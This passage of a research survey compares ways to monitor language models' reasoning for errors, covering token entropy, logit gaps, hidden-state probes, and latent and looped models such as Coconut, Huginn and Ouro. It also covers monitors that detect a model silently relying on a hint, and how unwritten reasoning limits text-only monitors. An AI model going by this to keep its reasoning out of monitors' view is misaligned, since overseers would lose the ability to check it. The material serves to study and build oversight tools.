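It is doubtful that much of this comes from the noise. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, five attempts without noise raised accuracy from 71.0% to 76.4%, and adding noise raised it only to 78.2%. Without any randomness, all five attempts would have given the same answer, so the paths must have differed for some other reason, probably ordinary sampling of the written tokens. Most of the method's success may therefore come from sampling several written responses. Jerge and Evans didn't compare the method with ordinary sampling as a way to detect errors, and they didn't test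 models trained to reason in hidden vectors.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason through hidden vectors, including Coconut and CODI. The tests either added Gaussian noise to each hidden vector or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 worked well for models based on GPT-2, while those based on Llama-3.2-1B needed 0.01 to 0.03. An operator therefore can't reuse one model's noise setting, or an agreement threshold based on it, for another model.

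Some models also barely benefit from the disturbance. A model based on Llama-3.2-1B solved 44.5% of GSM8K problems in a single undisturbed attempt and 64.9% in at least one of 16 attempts with dropout, but the figures for a 4-billion-parameter model using another hidden-vector method were 37.5% and 39.7%. Dropout rarely turned the second model's wrong answers into right ones, although it may have produced different wrong answers. With noise, late versions of Coconut trained on ProsQA would probably give nearly the same answer every time, whether right or wrong, since even replacing the states entirely rarely changed the output.

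You and colleagues also trained a scorer to choose among the disturbed attempts. To label a hidden step, they completed the reasoning from that point several times and recorded the share of right answers. The scorer learned to prefer the better of several candidate steps for the same question:

p⁽ⁿ⁾ = exp(r⁽ⁿ⁾) / Σₘ exp(r⁽ᵐ⁾)

where r⁽ⁿ⁾ is its score for candidate n. The software adds up an attempt's scores over all its steps and keeps the attempt with the highest total. On GSM8K, this gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for a majority vote and 28.9% for an untrained scorer. (The paper gives the number of attempts as eight in one place and 32 in another.)

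If the untrained scorer effectively chooses at random, the trained scorer's 6.5-point gain over it is evidence that it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question. Most results on hidden vectors don't test this. But the trained scorer needs access to hidden states and training questions with known answers, so it isn't a token-level monitor. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that a trained classifier can predict from a sequence of hidden steps whether the answer is correct.

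### Detecting reliance on a hint

The most direct comparison between monitoring written and hidden reasoning tested for reliance on hints rather than for errors. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when Llama-3.2-1B had used a hint in the question, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitors saw only the run with the hint.

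A model can rely on a hint without making an error. In this experiment the hint was always the correct answer, so whenever the model relied on it, the model gave a correct answer that it would have missed on its own. A perfect error detector would flag none of these answers.

The researchers compared four versions of the model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT. They first trained all four to make more use of hints, because some had barely used them. The first kind of monitor was a language model trained to read the visible output, which included reasoning only for the version that wrote it out. The second read text that the logit lens had extracted from the hidden steps, and the third was a probe on the hidden states at the answer tokens. The AUROCs below are for arithmetic (GSM8K) and commonsense questions (ECQA). They were calculated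 from the reported results on other datasets and the reported change from these two.

| Monitor and task | No reasoning | Written | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text, arithmetic | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Logit-lens text, arithmetic | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Probe, arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Visible text, commonsense | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Logit-lens text, commonsense | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
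| Probe, commonsense | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or hidden. On arithmetic, probes worked about equally well for all four versions. Written reasoning helped a monitor that could read only text, because when the model had relied on the hint, its final answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, the model could write a plausible argument for almost any answer, and written reasoning gave no advantage.

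The logit lens also did better here than expected from its entropy. On arithmetic, the words and numbers it extracted from the hidden steps nearly made up for the missing text, although the monitor needed training to use them. SIM-CoT's decoder, built to turn those steps back into text, was less useful. On commonsense questions, it produced the same uninformative phrase at every step.

None of these monitors used the answer-token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy or the logit gap would reveal reliance on a hint, let alone an error. The trained monitors also became less reliable on new kinds of questions. On a second set of commonsense questions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53 for SIM-CoT, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 for the model that wrote out its reasoning.

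## Do signals across loops show when a looped model is wrong?

Like continuous-thought models, looped models reason in hidden states, but they do so while computing each written token. A monitor can apply the output layer after every loop, not just the last, to get a reading for each loop at each position in the text.

### Huginn and Ouro

Most of the research uses two open-weight model families, Ouro and Huginn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro-1.4B, which has 24 layers and runs all of them four times per token. Huginn-3.5B has eight layers. Two process the input, the next four form a block that repeats 32 times by default, and the last two prepare the output. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) counts 96 layer applications per token in Ouro-1.4B and 132 in Huginn.

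If F is the repeated block and x the text so far, the hidden state and the token probabilities after loop t are:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, x)

pₜ = softmax(output(hₜ))

Ouro starts from the token embeddings, while Huginn starts from random noise and feeds in the processed input again at every pass. A 1,000-token response yields 4,000 distributions from Ouro and 32,000 from Huginn.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of what the extra passes do. Ouro processed a sentence about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the first loop, its middle layers represented only literal words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second loop they represented "Italy", and they continued to do so in the last two.

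The intermediate distributions are easier to trust than logit-lens readings from continuous-thought models, because looped models are trained to make predictions at many depths. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looped Transformers* that Ouro's training loss covers the prediction after every loop. Huginn's covers only the last loop, but the number of loops varies at random during training, so the loss is applied at many depths. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that Huginn's probabilities needed almost no correction for over- or underconfidence at different depths. The best temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means no correction. Entropy after 8 loops and after 32 should therefore be on roughly the same scale.

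### When to stop looping

Researchers mostly use these readings to save computation by ending the loops early. There are four common signals, each with a threshold τ or q:

- Entropy: stop when H(pₜ) < τ.
- Divergence: stop when KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) < τ, meaning that the latest loop barely changed the distribution. Huginn's developers use a threshold of 0.0005.
- Hidden-state change: stop when ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ < τ.
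- Exit gate: a small trained layer in Ouro gives λₜ, the probability of stopping at loop t if the model has not stopped already. The cumulative exit probability is Cₜ = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ), and the model stops at the first loop where Cₜ ≥ q. At the last loop, C is set to 1.

On Wikipedia text, Ouro's gate gave average probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for stopping at loops one to four. The cumulative values are 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1. A token with these values would stop at loop three if the threshold q is 0.5, and run all four loops if q is 0.6.

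### Accuracy against depth

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) tested the gate against fixed numbers of loops. The table shows Ouro-1.4B's average accuracy on four benchmarks where it writes out its answers, including GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Rule | Average loops per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 35.8% |
| Gate, q = 0.3 | 2.63 | 58.0% |
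| Always three loops | 3.00 | 60.5% |
| Gate, q = 0.5 | 3.21 | 62.4% |
| Always four loops | 4.00 | 64.2% |

The gated results lie slightly above a straight line between the fixed-depth results. But the gate seems to be a weak guide to which tokens are hard. Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all tokens stopped at loop two or three, usually the same loop as the token before. They attribute this to a training term that pushes every token's exit probabilities to spread out over the loops, however hard the token is. Exit depth would therefore give a monitor little variation for measuring difficulty.

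Simple signals do about as well as trained ones. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) tested Ouro-1.4B on 4,750 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, with one stopping decision per question. The thresholds were set on separate data so that the drop in accuracy and its bootstrap upper bound were both at most one percentage point. On average, the gate saved 18.6% of the loops, compared with 8.3% for the best fixed depth. A trained probe that combined entropy, top probability, the gate's output and other features saved 23.9%. Divergence between successive loops, which needs no training, came within about half a percentage point of the probe's savings.

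The ranking depends on how one sets the thresholds. When Pagadala dropped the upper-bound requirement, the gate saved 35.9% and the probe 33.7%, though most of these settings lost more than one point of accuracy on the test questions. Differences in how thresholds are set may help explain why earlier comparisons disagree. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that their gate was best at every budget on MMLU, with a hidden-state threshold one or two points behind. Pagadala reports that *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that simple readings often match or beat the gate.

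### A stopping signal is not an error signal

All four signals are meant to show whether another loop is worth running. Suppose that Ouro gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.99 from loop two onwards. Entropy is about 0.06 nats, the divergence between loops is close to zero, and the hidden state may hardly move. Every signal meets its threshold for stopping, as it would if the digit were right.

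The gate's training builds in the same blindness, even though it uses the correct next token. In the last stage of training, the target probability of continuing is:

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

Here σ is the logistic function and I is how much the latest loop lowered the loss on the correct token, or zero if it didn't. If the loss fell by 0.1 nats, w is 0.99. If the loop left the correct token's probability unchanged, I is zero and w is 0.44, the lowest value the formula allows. This holds whether that probability is 0.99 or 0.01, so the gate learns to treat an error that the latest loop didn't reduce the same way as a token the model already predicts correctly.

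Pagadala's probe has a different target but the same limitation. Its label is 1 if the model's current choice stays the same at every later loop, so a wrong answer that never changes is also labeled 1.

### Scores can move while the answer stays

Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, worked out exactly when a change in scores changes the answer. Let a be the leading answer after loop t and b a rival, with scores s. The present gap is g, and u is how far the rival gains on the leader between loop t and the last loop T:

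g_b = sₜ(a) − sₜ(b)

u_b = [s_T(b) − sₜ(b)] − [s_T(a) − sₜ(a)]

The leader stays ahead if g_b is larger than u_b for every rival. In this example the scores are log probabilities:

| Answer | Score at loop t | Score at last loop | Present gap (g) | Gain on A (u) | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.8 | – | – | – |
| B | −1.5 | −1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | −4.0 | −1.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

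The answer stays A throughout because C starts too far behind to catch up despite a large gain, and B, which starts close, hardly gains. Meanwhile, the entropy over the three candidates rises from 0.67 to 1.00 nats. A test that used only the smallest gap (1.0) and the largest gain (2.5) could not rule out a change of answer.

Luo and Yu compared matching each gain to the right rival with a test based only on how much the gaps could change. They used 32 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 32 from MMLU. Matching confirmed the final answer earlier by 22% to 34% of the total depth, which is seven to ten of Huginn's 32 loops and a little more than one of Ouro's four.

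A live monitor can't use this test because u depends on scores from the last loop. When the researchers used a window of four loops to predict agreement with the last loop, ranking by changes in the gaps did slightly worse than a simpler ranking by mean-centred scores.

### Does a late change of answer point to an error?

A looped model's answer can match its final answer early and still be wrong. Luo and Yu compared Huginn's answers at several loops with its answers at loop 32, the last loop, on 128 questions from each benchmark. At loop 16 on MMLU, 108 of the 128 answers already matched the final answers, but 68 of those 108 were wrong.

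Their counts can also be used to test whether the model is more likely to be wrong when it changes its answer. The AUROCs below are calculated from those counts, with any change after the given loop treated as a warning.

| Benchmark and loop | Changed, final answer right | Changed, final answer wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, loop 8 | 18 of 44 | 38 of 84 | 0.52 |
| MMLU, loop 16 | 4 of 44 | 16 of 84 | 0.55 |
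| ARC-Challenge, loop 8 | 21 of 27 | 56 of 101 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 16 | 9 of 27 | 20 of 101 | 0.43 |

On MMLU, changes in the answer across loops are nearly useless as a warning of error. On ARC-Challenge, answers that ended up right had changed more often than those that ended up wrong, possibly because a change can correct a mistake as well as introduce one.

This is a harsh test, though. The model had to choose among answer letters, and it got only 34% of the MMLU questions and 21% of the ARC questions right, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no monitor can detect. A stronger model might show a clearer pattern.

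### Errors and the last loop's probabilities

Few studies have directly tested whether token probabilities can detect errors in looped models. *LoopCD* (2026) averaged entropy over each response to GSM8K and found that wrong responses generally had higher average entropy than right ones. Ordinary models usually show the same pattern, but the *LoopCD* comparison pools responses to different questions.

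*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports AUROCs for a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model with extra reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, three measures of token confidence had an AUROC of 0.569 and three measures of length had 0.687. Length had an unfair advantage because responses were limited to 224 tokens. On 600 other problems, only 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit, but when Kirin doubled it, 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct. Many of the original errors were therefore probably responses that the limit cut off.

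A more careful test used artificial logic puzzles and only the first 48 tokens of each response, before the model had stated an answer. The mean and minimum log probability of those tokens had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. A probe on the hidden states from all four loops reached an AUROC of 0.758.

Much of the probe's lead came from recognising hard puzzles. On 1,164 new puzzles, the probe reached 0.683, and token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, reached 0.681. Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and puzzle facts.

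The probe may have detected how early a response reached its answer more than whether its logic was faulty. In most pairs, the wrong response reached its answer sooner, and the probe picked the right response in 76% of those pairs. In the remaining pairs, it picked the right response 52% of the time. Within puzzles, a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the signal was also present in the text. On GSM8K, the probe's within-question score was 53%, which is consistent with guessing.

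The weak result for token probabilities may not be due to looping. Early tokens carried no within-question signal in Zhou and colleagues' ordinary reasoning models either. Kirin also took the probabilities after the sampling software had sharpened them and cut off unlikely tokens. If the software keeps only the tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability, leading tokens at 0.96 and 0.9999 both end up at 1. This erases the differences that the logit gap depends on, and the logit gap was the better signal in Zhou and colleagues' data.

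Kirin's last-loop test also leaves out the second axis. Nobody appears to have published a within-question AUROC for the change in entropy or logit gap from one loop to the next. Measuring this on Ouro would take little extra compute, because the released code runs all four loops for every token even when the gate selects an earlier loop.

Later loops may be more useful to monitor than the first. In a separate test, Kirin trained probes on Ouro's eighth layer to pick the best of several finished answers, where random choice succeeds 28% of the time. The probes succeeded 40% of the time with states from the first loop, 56% with the second and 63% with the third. If token probabilities follow the same pattern, those from the first loop would add little on their own, but they could still serve as a baseline for measuring how much the later loops changed.

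### The latent classifier for Huginn

*Latent Thinking Optimization* reports the highest figures for error detection in a looped model. It trains a small classifier on Huginn's hidden states from all 32 passes to predict whether the answer is right. Huginn starts from random noise, so the same question can produce different hidden states and different answers. For each training problem, the paper samples five runs and labels each by whether its answer is right.

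On new problems, the classifier had an AUROC close to 1.0 for SVAMP (grade-school arithmetic problems) and about 0.8 for MBPP (short Python programming tasks). Accuracy rose as the classifier used more passes, then levelled off.

These results pool different problems, so the classifier may partly be recognising hard ones. The paper gives no AUROC for runs of the same problem.

The study gives some evidence that hidden states differ between right and wrong runs on the same problem. The researchers sampled 100 runs for each problem, chose problems that had both right and wrong answers, and plotted the hidden states in three dimensions. Right and wrong runs followed different paths and ended in different places. The right runs stayed close together, while the wrong ones were more scattered.

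A simpler possible explanation for the plots is that the last hidden states mostly encode the number the model is about to write. All the right runs of an arithmetic problem give the same number, while the wrong runs may give several, so right runs would cluster and wrong runs would scatter whatever the quality of the reasoning. A monitor also needs one rule that separates right from wrong runs across problems, and the plots don't show that such a rule exists.

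The classifier's input also includes the hidden states at every token of the output, so it can classify only finished answers.

Better evidence comes from using the classifier to choose among runs on the same problem. The method the paper is named after favours runs that the classifier rates as more likely to be right, and the researchers report that this significantly improves accuracy. Recognising hard problems could not help with that choice, so the classifier probably does separate right from wrong runs to some extent, though less cleanly than an AUROC near 1.0 suggests.

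The paper also reports higher "entropy" for right runs than for wrong ones. This entropy measures how varied the features in the hidden states are, not how spread out the next-token probabilities are, so the finding doesn't contradict the usual pattern of higher token entropy in wrong answers. An operator who applied it to token entropy would set the alarm to flag low entropy instead of high.

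## Do monitors that read hidden states do better?

The output layer computes a model's logits from its last hidden state, so that state contains everything a token-level monitor reads at the same position. A probe on hidden states can therefore use the same information and more. But unlike entropy, a probe has to be trained on labelled examples to learn which features go with errors, and those features may not predict errors on other questions.

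### Detecting a planted error

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether probes can detect a mistake in the text a model is building on. From 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, they made 500 correct traces and 900 with a wrong intermediate result. The wrong result might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, and later steps used it.

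For each model, the team trained a linear probe to tell corrupted contexts from correct ones and compared it with six token signals, including entropy and the top-two gap. They then tested whether the same probe could predict which corrupted traces would lead to a failed final answer. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model | Planted error, probe | Planted error, best token signal | Failed answer, same probe |
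|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe is far better at detecting planted errors, but the comparison favours it. The token signals cover only what the model wrote after the error. A template wrote the error itself, and the test ignores the probability the model gave to it. A model that reads "3 × 5 = 16" would probably give "16" a low probability, which a monitor could flag. (This would help less with a model's own mistakes, since models mostly write tokens they consider likely.)

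The probe may also be partly detecting unusual numbers and words. Goel and colleagues report that a probe on the average of the prompt's input embeddings, which depends only on the tokens in the prompt, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. However, when they trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on the fifth, the AUROC was never below 0.916, so the probes hadn't just learned the signs of each kind.

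### Why the same probe fails to predict wrong answers

The chance-level results in the last column don't show that hidden states lack information about failure. The probe learned to separate corrupted contexts from correct ones, and the failure test includes only corrupted ones. A perfect probe would score all of them near 1, and those scores wouldn't distinguish the contexts that lead to failure from the rest.

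The published formula also defines failure narrowly. A corrupted trace counts as a failure only if the model answered incorrectly from it but correctly from the matching correct trace. If the model was wrong both times, the trace counts as a non-failure. With thinking off, the models solved only 23% to 31% of problems from correct traces, so most of the "non-failures" were probably wrong answers too.

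There also seem to have been few failures to predict. The percentages for Qwen3-4B match 86 problems per condition. With thinking on, the model solved 11 of them from correct traces and one from corrupted traces, which leaves 10 or 11 failures. With so few failures, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, so the 0.50 in the table is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Thinking on and off

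Turning on thinking in Qwen3-4B hardly changed the probe's AUROC for planted errors, but peak entropy had an AUROC of 0.308, which is below chance because entropy peaked lower after a planted error than after correct text.

It is unclear how much of this reversal comes from thinking. The published table of entropy results doesn't include Qwen3-4B with thinking off. For the two Llama models, the table gives exactly 0.500 on both tests, which usually means every trace had the same score or the software filled in a default.

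The probe's stability is also unsurprising, because it reads the prompt, and the prompts in the two modes differ only in the template around the problem. The published AUROCs for unseen kinds of error are the same in both modes to three decimal places.

The thinking mode also doesn't seem to have worked properly. Accuracy on clean problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8%, and on corrupted ones from 27.9% to 1.2%. Responses to corrupted problems averaged only 90 tokens, very short for a reasoning model, so a token limit may have cut them off. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how either monitor would do on a model that reasons successfully.

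### Probes trained on wrong answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solve MATH-500 problems step by step. For each model, they trained a probe on 100 responses to predict directly from the hidden state at a response's last token whether the final answer was wrong.

On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.676 for the response's log probability and 0.823 for agreement among five samples. Probes for four other models scored between 0.724 and 0.852 on new problems, and the highest score was for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The 72B model's probe scored 0.977, but only in cross-validation on the 100 training problems. The 1.5B model's probe fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems.

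Some of these probes may partly detect unfinished responses. The 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3B model solved 53%, which suggests that the 512-token limit cut off many of the 72B model's responses. A response that stops mid-calculation counts as wrong, and its last token looks different from the end of a finished answer. Testing the probes on finished responses alone would show how much this matters.

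The signal seemed to appear early. In a test on 89 problems, a probe on the hidden state after the first step reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the full response. A classifier based on word frequencies in the first step reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally before they appear in the text. But the test used only one response per problem, so the probe may have been detecting which problems were hard, as token signals do in the first 1,000 tokens.

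The two studies gave their probes different jobs:

| | Goel and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Planted by a template | The model's own reasoning |
| Probe learned to separate | Corrupted and correct contexts | Wrong and right final answers |
| Hidden state comes from | The prompt | The response |
| Failure test includes | Corrupted traces only | All responses |

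These findings are compatible because a probe trained on failures can predict failure, even if one trained on corrupted text detects corruption instead. Goel and colleagues could check this by training a second probe on failures from their own experiments, though they would need many more failures to do so.

### Attempts to repair the errors

Both teams also tried to use their probes to improve answers. Yuan and colleagues subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation, which raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points and lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points at the strongest setting. Mixing the hidden states equally with those from a correct response reduced that model's accuracy from 65% to zero. Asking the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1 point.

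Goel and colleagues tested two ways of correcting errors on 65 corrupted traces with Qwen2.5-3B. Having the model rewrite the step before an alarm corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Using the probe to choose among four new continuations corrected four wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

Yuan and colleagues describe the signal as diagnostic, not causal, which isn't a problem for a monitor because it only has to flag errors. In a fourth attempt, they sampled 12 responses per problem and kept the one to which the probe gave the lowest error score. Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model, the probe's choice was slightly worse than a random one. These results are more worrying, because a probe that could tell right from wrong responses to the same question should have done better.

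### Calibration on new questions

A probe can still help estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, using factual questions and two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. They read the hidden state after the chain of thought, just before the answer, and trained each probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. The table shows Qwen3-14B's calibration error on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten responses per question.

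| Dataset | Accuracy | Confidence stated by the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe stayed fairly well calibrated on three datasets it wasn't trained on, even though accuracy varied from 7% to 44%. Across both models, its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. Changing the task hurt calibration more than changing the dataset did. On MATH-500, the probe's scores still helped rank answers, but they no longer matched the actual chance that an answer was right.

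Xi and colleagues compared the probe with the model's verbalized confidence, not with token probabilities. Entropy mapped to probabilities using the same 10,000 questions would be a useful baseline.

### Right and wrong responses to the same question

The same study also gives the clearest result on whether probes can tell right from wrong responses to the same question. Their within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples. Choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

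Yuan and colleagues' smaller test supports the same conclusion. They sampled five responses to each of 50 problems and compared probe scores on the problems where a model gave both right and wrong answers (13 to 24 per model). For four ordinary models, wrong responses scored higher by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, that means an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69. For the distilled DeepSeek model, wrong responses scored slightly lower, but with only 14 problems the difference could easily be due to chance.

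In Zhou and colleagues' data, the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.615 over the whole response and 0.651 over its last 5%. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. But they give little reason to think that an ordinary probe would solve the problem that limits token-level monitors. Most probes are trained on a mix of questions, so they can do well by recognising the hard ones. A probe trained on pairs of responses to the same question, like the scorer for continuous-thought models described earlier, couldn't use that shortcut.

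### The path of the hidden states

Other methods measure how hidden states change over the chain. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divide the reasoning into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each. If h₁ to h_N are the averages at one layer, they compute:

- Net change: ‖h_N − h₁‖ / N
- Cumulative change: the sum of ‖hₙ − hₙ₋₁‖ over all segments
- Aligned change: the average cosine similarity between each step hₙ − hₙ₋₁ and the overall change h_N − h₁

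Each measure is an average over the layers and needs no training. Correct answers tended to have more net change, more aligned change and less cumulative change, so their hidden states tended to move more directly towards the end point.

The team tested three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and route-planning problems, with five responses per problem. The three measures had average AUROCs of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73, compared with 0.44 for entropy and 0.59 for the gap between the top two logits. But the team measured entropy and the logit gap only at the first token after an inserted "Final Answer:". Little uncertainty may remain at that point, as in the earlier example of chains that split between 12 and 15.

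All three measures also depend on length. Suppose the hidden state takes steps of size 1 in unrelated directions, which says nothing about the quality of the reasoning:

| Steps | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 64 | 0.125 |

Every measure scores shorter chains as more likely to be right. Length alone had an AUROC of about 0.69 in Braun and colleagues' tests, so the trajectory measures might not add much. But picking the shortest of five answers was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote, while using the trajectory measures to accept an answer early was 2.6 points more accurate and used 48% fewer tokens. The comparison is uneven because the trajectory method falls back on a majority vote when no answer passes its threshold.

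One test by Vilas and colleagues suggests that hidden states may help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question early on. After 2,000 tokens, a small classifier trained on the net and cumulative change in hidden states chose one of five attempts to continue. Accuracy was on average 2.1 points higher than with a majority vote over all five finished attempts, with 61% fewer tokens. Recognising a hard question can't help with this choice, because all five attempts answer the same question. On AIME, though, the gain was only one or two problems per model. The paper also doesn't compare the classifier's choice with continuing a random attempt.

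In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) track a trained probe's score from token to token, then train a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as how often it crosses its mean. They tested seven reasoning models. The probe's score alone had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. When they trained the second classifier on six MATH topics and tested it on the seventh, it beat the probe in 38 of 49 cases, by 0.063 on average.

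The improvement carried over less well between datasets. A classifier trained on MATH scored 0.187 lower on GSM8K than one trained on GSM8K. For the five Qwen and Llama models, a classifier trained on one dataset gave no gain on the other. The two Gemma models gained 0.243 and 0.566 on GSM8K, where their original probes were weakest. A second classifier can gain a lot just by reversing the scores of a probe that ranks answers backwards. The classifiers also did nearly as well with the first 5% of the chain as with all of it, which again suggests that they mainly recognise hard questions.

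More complicated measurements don't always help. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the relationships between a step's tokens change from layer to layer. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a classifier using these measurements and response length had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.532, compared with 0.507 for entropy and 0.514 for length alone. The model got 34.8% of the problems wrong, so flagging every response would have scored 0.516.

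### Combining hidden states with entropy

Braun and colleagues avoid correctness labels by starting from words that express doubt or certainty. Their method, U-Lens, finds the directions in the hidden states that make such words more likely later in the text. It then measures how well the hidden state at the end-of-thinking marker lines up with the doubt directions, A, and multiplies this by the mean entropy of the reasoning, H̄:

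S = A · H̄

Over three models and four benchmarks, Braun and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.673 for entropy and 0.686 for length. They also compared only responses of similar length to the same benchmark, by sorting the responses into ten groups by token count:

| Model | Length | Mean entropy | Feature-Gaps | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.521 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.684 |
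| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.527 | 0.689 | 0.635 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.523 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.683 |

With length controlled, Feature-Gaps, a hidden-state method that uses labelled data, did no better than entropy on Gemma and worse on the other two models. U-Lens beat entropy on all three, by 0.02 to 0.06. This is good evidence that hidden states add information beyond entropy and length, but the improvement is much smaller than Yuan and colleagues' results suggest. The comparison still pools different questions.

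When Braun and colleagues added the doubt directions to a model's hidden states, its output became more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. So these directions can influence what a model writes, but making a model express doubt is much easier than making it reason correctly.

### What hidden-state monitors cost

Running a linear probe takes almost no computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, it multiplies 4,096 numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. But the operator needs access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models through a text interface don't normally provide. Xi and colleagues partly removed this requirement by replacing the confidence stated in a model's own responses with the probe's score, then training the base model on the edited responses. The training requires access to the weights, but the trained model doesn't need a probe. On new factual datasets,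 the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

The number of labelled examples varies a lot. Yuan and colleagues got nearly their best cross-validated result with 20 problems, while Xi and colleagues used 10,000 questions. Labels from one task may help little on another. On ARC-Challenge, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.69 when trained on that benchmark and 0.55 when trained on maths. The probes for reliance on hints had the same problem, and the AUROC of Huginn's hidden-state classifier also varied by task.

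A new model usually needs a new probe. Hidden states in different models can have different sizes, and even when the sizes match, the same position in the vector may not mean the same thing. Smaller changes can matter too. When Xi and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 and reselected their probes, the best layer for Ministral moved from 20 to 24. U-Lens needs no labels, but it needs a new estimate of how each model's hidden states affect its later output. The trajectory measures need no training, though an operator still has to set their thresholds.

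Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers monitors that read internal activations increasingly urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within 18 months, including such monitors. They are meant to catch unwanted behaviour, not wrong answers, but Lindsey's reason for the urgency also applies to token-level monitors, because methods that read only a model's output may catch less as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

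## How should a monitor be built for each kind of model?

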